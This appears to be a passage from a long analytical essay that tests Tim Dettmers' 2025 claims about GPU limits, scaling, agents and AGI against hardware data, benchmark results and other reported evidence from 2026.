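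| Source of progress | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | About 200 times with current approaches, and about 10^6 near the physical limit |
| Chip production | About 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth, and another 10^9 with all the sun's energy |

For software, Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29. Humans would then learn about 10^5 times as efficiently. Forethought multiplies this by another 10^4 to 10^10 because people spend little of their lives studying, could learn from better material, and have brains with biological constraints. The combined estimate is about 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12.

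The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations implies a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's estimate. At the 10^21 FLOP/s in Dettmers' 2015 essay, a lifetime of learning would take 10^30 operations, and GPT-6 would already be more efficient than a person. Byrnes's corrections to that figure would restore most of the brain's efficiency advantage. Forethought's extra factor is largely a judgment about how much better an algorithm could be than a brain.

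For chips, Forethought uses Landauer's principle, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Assuming ten erasures per 8-bit operation, it calculates a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in 2025. However, the principle does not determine the energy needed to move data across a chip, which is Dettmers' main concern. Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain from current approaches is more relevant to his argument. Although the estimate is for operations per joule and he refers to performance per dollar, it is hard to reconcile with his statement that GPUs "can no longer be meaningfully improved".

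The production figure is based on the assumptions that AI could use 100 times its current share of the world's electricity and that solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by 3,000. Nobody knows whether that would be affordable. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits. So Dettmers could accept the estimates and still predict that developers will stop paying for more scaling, but he could not also claim that digital computation is close to its physical limits.

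### Agents for code, writing and email

On January 13, 2026, Dettmers published "Use Agents or Be Left Behind?", a guide based on eight months of automating his own work, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Code. He argues that agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and that people who can't use them will struggle to find good jobs. Before working in AI, he spent three years in industrial automation in Germany, where he learned to time each step of a process before deciding whether to automate it.

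He applies this method to his own work with mixed results. A blog post that used to take days now takes about three hours, and a four-page grant proposal takes an hour and a half. He also spent two months and more than 100 hours building a system to sort email and draft replies, but when he timed himself, ordinary Gmail was faster. He still had to read the summaries and correct the drafts. Even if the system had saved 30 seconds per message, he would have had to process 12,000 messages to recover 100 hours.

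The email experiment supports his view that a capable model does not automatically make work more productive. But much of the effort went into checking the agent's output, and a more reliable agent would need less checking, so the failure is weak evidence about what later agents could do.

Dettmers also argues that people would still have to direct agents that "can do everything". The supply of GPUs is limited, so the agents cannot do everything at once and somebody must decide which tasks matter. This is a reasonable argument that human preferences will remain important, but it doesn't establish how many jobs will remain. It also concerns a world in which AI is already as capable as the AGI he rejects.

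The advice fits the AGI post's emphasis on economic diffusion, and using agents for writing does not require AGI as Dettmers defines it. The two posts differ more on the value of software. In December he wrote that more software would not improve outcomes much where existing programs were good enough, but in January he wrote that engineers who use agents are more valuable because they can produce more software that "still has significant value".

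Dettmers also discloses in the January post that an AI model generated more than 95% of the text in both posts. He describes talking into a microphone while doing other things, using agents to turn the transcript into a post in his style, and then editing it. A Hacker News commenter had already guessed that the AGI post was "mostly Claude written", and another thought it would be ironic if a language model had written an argument about the limits of AI.

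AI authorship makes the exact wording less reliable as evidence of what Dettmers thinks. The claim that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, for example, could be his own simplification or a mistake by the model that he didn't catch. He is still responsible for what he published, and AI authorship does not make the argument wrong.

### A coding agent trained on a small budget

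The other January post, published on the 27th, describes SERA, a coding agent that Dettmers built with a small team at the Allen Institute for AI, using 32 GPUs at first and 96 later. In earlier experiments, he had used software fixes alone to improve a model with 8 billion parameters. The model initially solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, partly because it miscopied function names. Matching each name to the closest real one raised its score to 7%, and repairing unfinished commands raised it to 14%. Further fixes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored with the tools of the time.

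SERA trains a small model on examples from a larger one. The researchers choose a function in working code and tell the larger model there is a bug somewhere downstream, even though there may be none. The model usually finds something to improve, such as a missing check or poor documentation. It then writes a description of the problem and tries to solve it again from that description. The researchers check how much the two solutions overlap instead of running expensive tests. With 51 types of bug, a program of 1,000 functions can yield 51,000 examples.

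Generating 7,000 examples took 19 GPU-days. Dettmers reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them matched its teacher, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, on the code it had specialized in, and surpassed it with more data. He "would not be surprised" if academic labs matched the best coding agents on private code by the end of 2026. This is a narrower target than matching them on all software, and the small model can be trained on code that was not in the large companies' training data.

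The project supports Dettmers' warning in the AGI post that small teams could erode the advantage of companies with enormous data centers. But SERA learns from a model that took far more computation to train, so its low cost depends partly on other developers' earlier spending. If better methods can keep reducing the computation needed for a task, AI can continue to improve after GPUs stop getting cheaper.

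## The post's claims against the events of 2026

The events of 2026 already test much of what Dettmers wrote in December 2025. His claims about GPUs described the present, so current data can support or refute them. He expected rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027 and scaling to become infeasible within one or two years, so both periods run to the end of 2027.

### Performance per dollar

Dettmers dated the peak of GPU performance per dollar to around 2018. Epoch AI has calculated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and found that it rose about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

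Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score, so lower precision alone can't explain the rise. The measure's main weakness is that a chip's peak speed can differ greatly from its speed on a real job.

A longer comparison is more favorable to Dettmers. Nvidia's GB300, the later Blackwell chip, delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. Performance per dollar rose roughly tenfold by the A100 of 2020, helped by Tensor Cores, which are on his list of one-off features, and then about fourfold over the next five years. The GB300 leads the earlier GB200 because of faster 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the GB200 delivers more performance per dollar than the GB300 and about three times as much as the A100, a doubling roughly every three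 years.

Performance per dollar did not peak in 2018, although it has grown more slowly at fixed precision. Nvidia's profit margins may explain part of the slowdown. Google's TPU v6e delivers more than twice the GB300's performance per dollar, but this overstates its advantage because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Dettmers also wrote that the last generation of significant GPU improvements had essentially arrived. Rubin, the GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, is the first real test. The table gives peak speeds in units of 10^15 FLOP/s, with the Rubin figures from Tom's Hardware and the others from 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*:

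| Precision | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | None | 10 | 15 | 35 |

Nvidia advertises 50 for Rubin at 4 bits, but that figure relies on sparsity, a way of skipping calculations that involve zeros.

Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 and 4 bits. The B200 already supported all three formats, so these are gains at equal precision. The 16-bit gain is still modest, amounting to a doubling every three years, which is slower than the historical trend Rahman found at that precision in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

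The step from the H100 to the B200 looks larger, at 2.5 times, because the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one. Each piece is only about 1.3 times as fast as the H100's. Dettmers had allowed for gains from this kind of packaging. Rubin also has two such pieces, so its improvement over the B200 must come from the silicon itself. Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, has four pieces and twice Rubin's advertised 4-bit speed, which would mean no gain per piece.

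Performance on a real model improved more than the peak speeds suggest. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, reported that a Vera Rubin rack running the model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5 times the performance of a GB200 rack per dollar and 5.4 times per megawatt. Both racks connect 72 GPUs, so the number of GPUs does not explain the difference. Memory, networking and software probably contributed. The results come from engineering samples running one model, so the advantage in ordinary use could be smaller or larger.

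Even a much smaller advantage would be significant, and Dettmers' claim about the last generation now looks wrong. His forecast for racks is still unresolved, because gains could be large in 2026 and still run out in 2027.

### Memory is still the bottleneck

Dettmers' argument about memory movement has held up better. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that GPU memory bandwidth rises two to three times per generation while memory latency "has not improved at all". Bandwidth is how much data arrives per second, and latency is how long the processor waits for any one piece. Rubin fits the pattern, with 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth against the B200's 8.

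Latency matters most when a chip serves one user as fast as possible. SemiAnalysis calculated that a server with eight B200 GPUs has enough bandwidth to generate about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a large open-weight model, at 4 bits. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens per second. Such software runs thousands of separate kernels, and the GPU sits idle while each one starts and stops.

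A program called TileRT avoids these pauses with a mega-kernel, the approach that Fu and Dettmers discussed in January. At 8 bits it reached 494 tokens per second, 3.6 times the best conventional result at that precision. This supports Fu's point that better software can get much more out of existing chips. But TileRT serves only one request at a time, so it gives up total output for speed. In one comparison, conventional software on newer GPUs produced about 50% more tokens per GPU, but at less than half the speed for each user.

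### Where the extra computing power came from

Epoch AI's sales estimates add to the evidence against Dettmers' claim that progress used to need only "roughly linear costs":

| | First quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | $3.8 billion | $60 billion | 16 times |
| Performance per dollar | 5.6 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.5 times |
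| Total performance sold | 2.1 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 40 times |

Performance here is measured in bit-operations per second. Most of the growth came from spending more money. These figures include chips that serve users, so they do not give the cost of training a model. But if training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, as it did until 2024, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, training costs roughly triple annually.

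Software has been a larger source of savings than hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year.

Dettmers' claims about the future are better supported. Chip spending grew about 2.7-fold a year over this period. Two more years at that rate would take it to about $450 billion a quarter, or $1.8 trillion a year. Developers could run out of money around the time he expects scaling to end, though the limit would be financial rather than physical.

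### What AI systems could do by November

In late 2025 Dettmers suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau. The results of 2026 show no plateau.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score.

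The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Mathematics changed even faster. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In a December LessWrong post, "Quantifying the mathocalypse", djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

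None of this is AGI in Dettmers' sense, which includes physical work. AI also seems to fall short of a purely cognitive definition, since the best agent still fails on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Computer-checkable proofs are among the cleanest kinds of work, so the mathematics results are weak evidence of how quickly that gap will close.

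It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Epoch AI estimates that buyers acquired about three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, which gave developers far more hardware for the models of 2026. That fits Fu's argument that the models of 2025 were a lagging indicator. But changing only the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points, and better training methods could account for much of the rest. Either way, Dettmers was wrong about the plateau, though his forecast that scaling has one or two years left could still be right.

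### AI that speeds up AI research

Dettmers thinks that a superintelligence would find little left to improve in AI software and that diminishing returns would prevent runaway self-improvement. The best evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

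The estimate covers one company and only tasks with clear goals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. OpenAI describes a similar trend. Schäfer reported in *OpenAI*, a September 2026 news article, that the company believes it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", because its models can quickly do tasks that take researchers several days.

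Helping with research is different from taking it over. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), an Epoch AI report on a test called InnovationEval, gives an early answer of "No".

A single doubling of the pace could be the start of a longer acceleration, or it could come from automating the easiest parts of the work, after which the harder parts limit the pace. Dettmers could still be right that no runaway will happen. But if AI can double the rate of improvement, there was more room for improvement than his account suggests.

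### Adoption, open-weight models and memory chips

Dettmers warned that open-weight models could erode the value of the big labs' infrastructure. American companies are using these models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and good enough. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The best Chinese models remain some months behind the strongest American ones.

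But data centers have not become the "liability" he feared. AI companies are buying so much memory that other industries are running short. The research firm IDC says supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. The shortage shows that demand for AI hardware is still strong, even with cheap models available. It is a shortage of factory output, so it is not evidence that memory technology has reached a limit.

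Dettmers' view that economic benefits depend on adoption has more support. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, even though models had become much better. But the survey measured only whether there was an effect, so it would not show growing benefits at companies that already had one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This fits Dettmers' December argument that more software has diminishing returns. It could also mean that testing and review have not caught up with the code.

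### General-purpose robots

Dettmers expected robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world is expensive. The available evidence from 2026 is thin but mostly suggests that general-purpose robots are immature. In *TWIRL #23*, a newsletter on robot learning, Carr (2026) explains that such a robot combines a slow model that reasons about the task with faster ones that turn its plans into movement. The two fastest layers, which handle quick visual control and reflexes, "barely exist at this point", so the robot cannot dodge a baseball even though it can plan to make a sandwich.

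Latency is a problem for robots too, because reflexes need very fast responses. We can't tell from this engineering obstacle whether the remaining physical tasks are worth automating. Dettmers' forecast on that question has neither failed nor passed a serious test.

### What Dettmers has said since January

A few weeks after his January guide to agents, Dettmers repeated his view of GPUs in *The best model for your team?*, on a podcast for software engineers. He added that the room for innovation in racks was "quickly filling up" and that progress would need "new levels" of improvement. He mentioned brains as a more efficient alternative, but said a company cannot copy one and sell it as a reliable product.

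Dettmers had become much more enthusiastic about agents. He said the number of tokens a person generates was now a rough measure of productivity, and that his own use was doubling about every ten days. That rate cannot have lasted long, since it would mean a thousandfold increase in 100 days. He expected token prices to fall a little further and then rise "very soon" as demand outgrew the hardware. In September, the abstract for his talk in Cohere Labs' *Frontier Local AI* (2026) cited "rising AI costs" as a reason to run models on personal hardware. The phrase could refer to higher prices or just more use.

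Later that month, Dettmers (2026) wrote in *dlab Open Source Week* that agents had cut a year of research to weeks or sometimes days. He predicted a renaissance in academia, where limited resources would push researchers toward better ideas. His lab had an agent improve, without feedback, the kernels in its software for running models on Apple computers. The result was a 35-billion-parameter model that ran at 450 tokens per second with 1.5 bits per parameter.

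This result fits poorly with the December post, which treated the gains from lower precision as finished. Dettmers also says that the lab's software can run a 125-billion-parameter model on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model is held in that memory, each parameter gets about 1.5 bits. A popular 27-billion-parameter model could use up to 7 bits per parameter in the same space. His 2022 research with Zettlemoyer favored 4 bits over anything lower, but this model has many more parameters at far lower precision. He calls its output "high-quality" without comparing it with that of a 4-bit version. The software also saves memory but not necessarily arithmetic, so this may be the kind of trade-off he predicted, though it does make large models usable on much cheaper machines.

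In another experiment, he asked an agent to find and work on a current problem in bioinformatics, a field he does not know well. Within about two hours it had developed what he describes as the best heuristic method in the literature, though it did not beat the best methods overall. It had also found faults in the data researchers use to evaluate the problem. He also says the system outperforms research agents from Google and Sakana AI while running entirely offline.

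These results make it more plausible that academic labs could match the best coding agents on private code by the end of 2026, as he suggested in January. With less than a month left, the prediction remains unconfirmed. On the podcast he said specialized models were "not quite there yet" and that he wanted to extend the SERA method to models of about 350 billion parameters. He also said a company needs its own tests to make the comparison, because developers have almost certainly trained their models on the public ones. The research results he announced in September measure a different ability, and the best commercial agents have improved a great deal since January.
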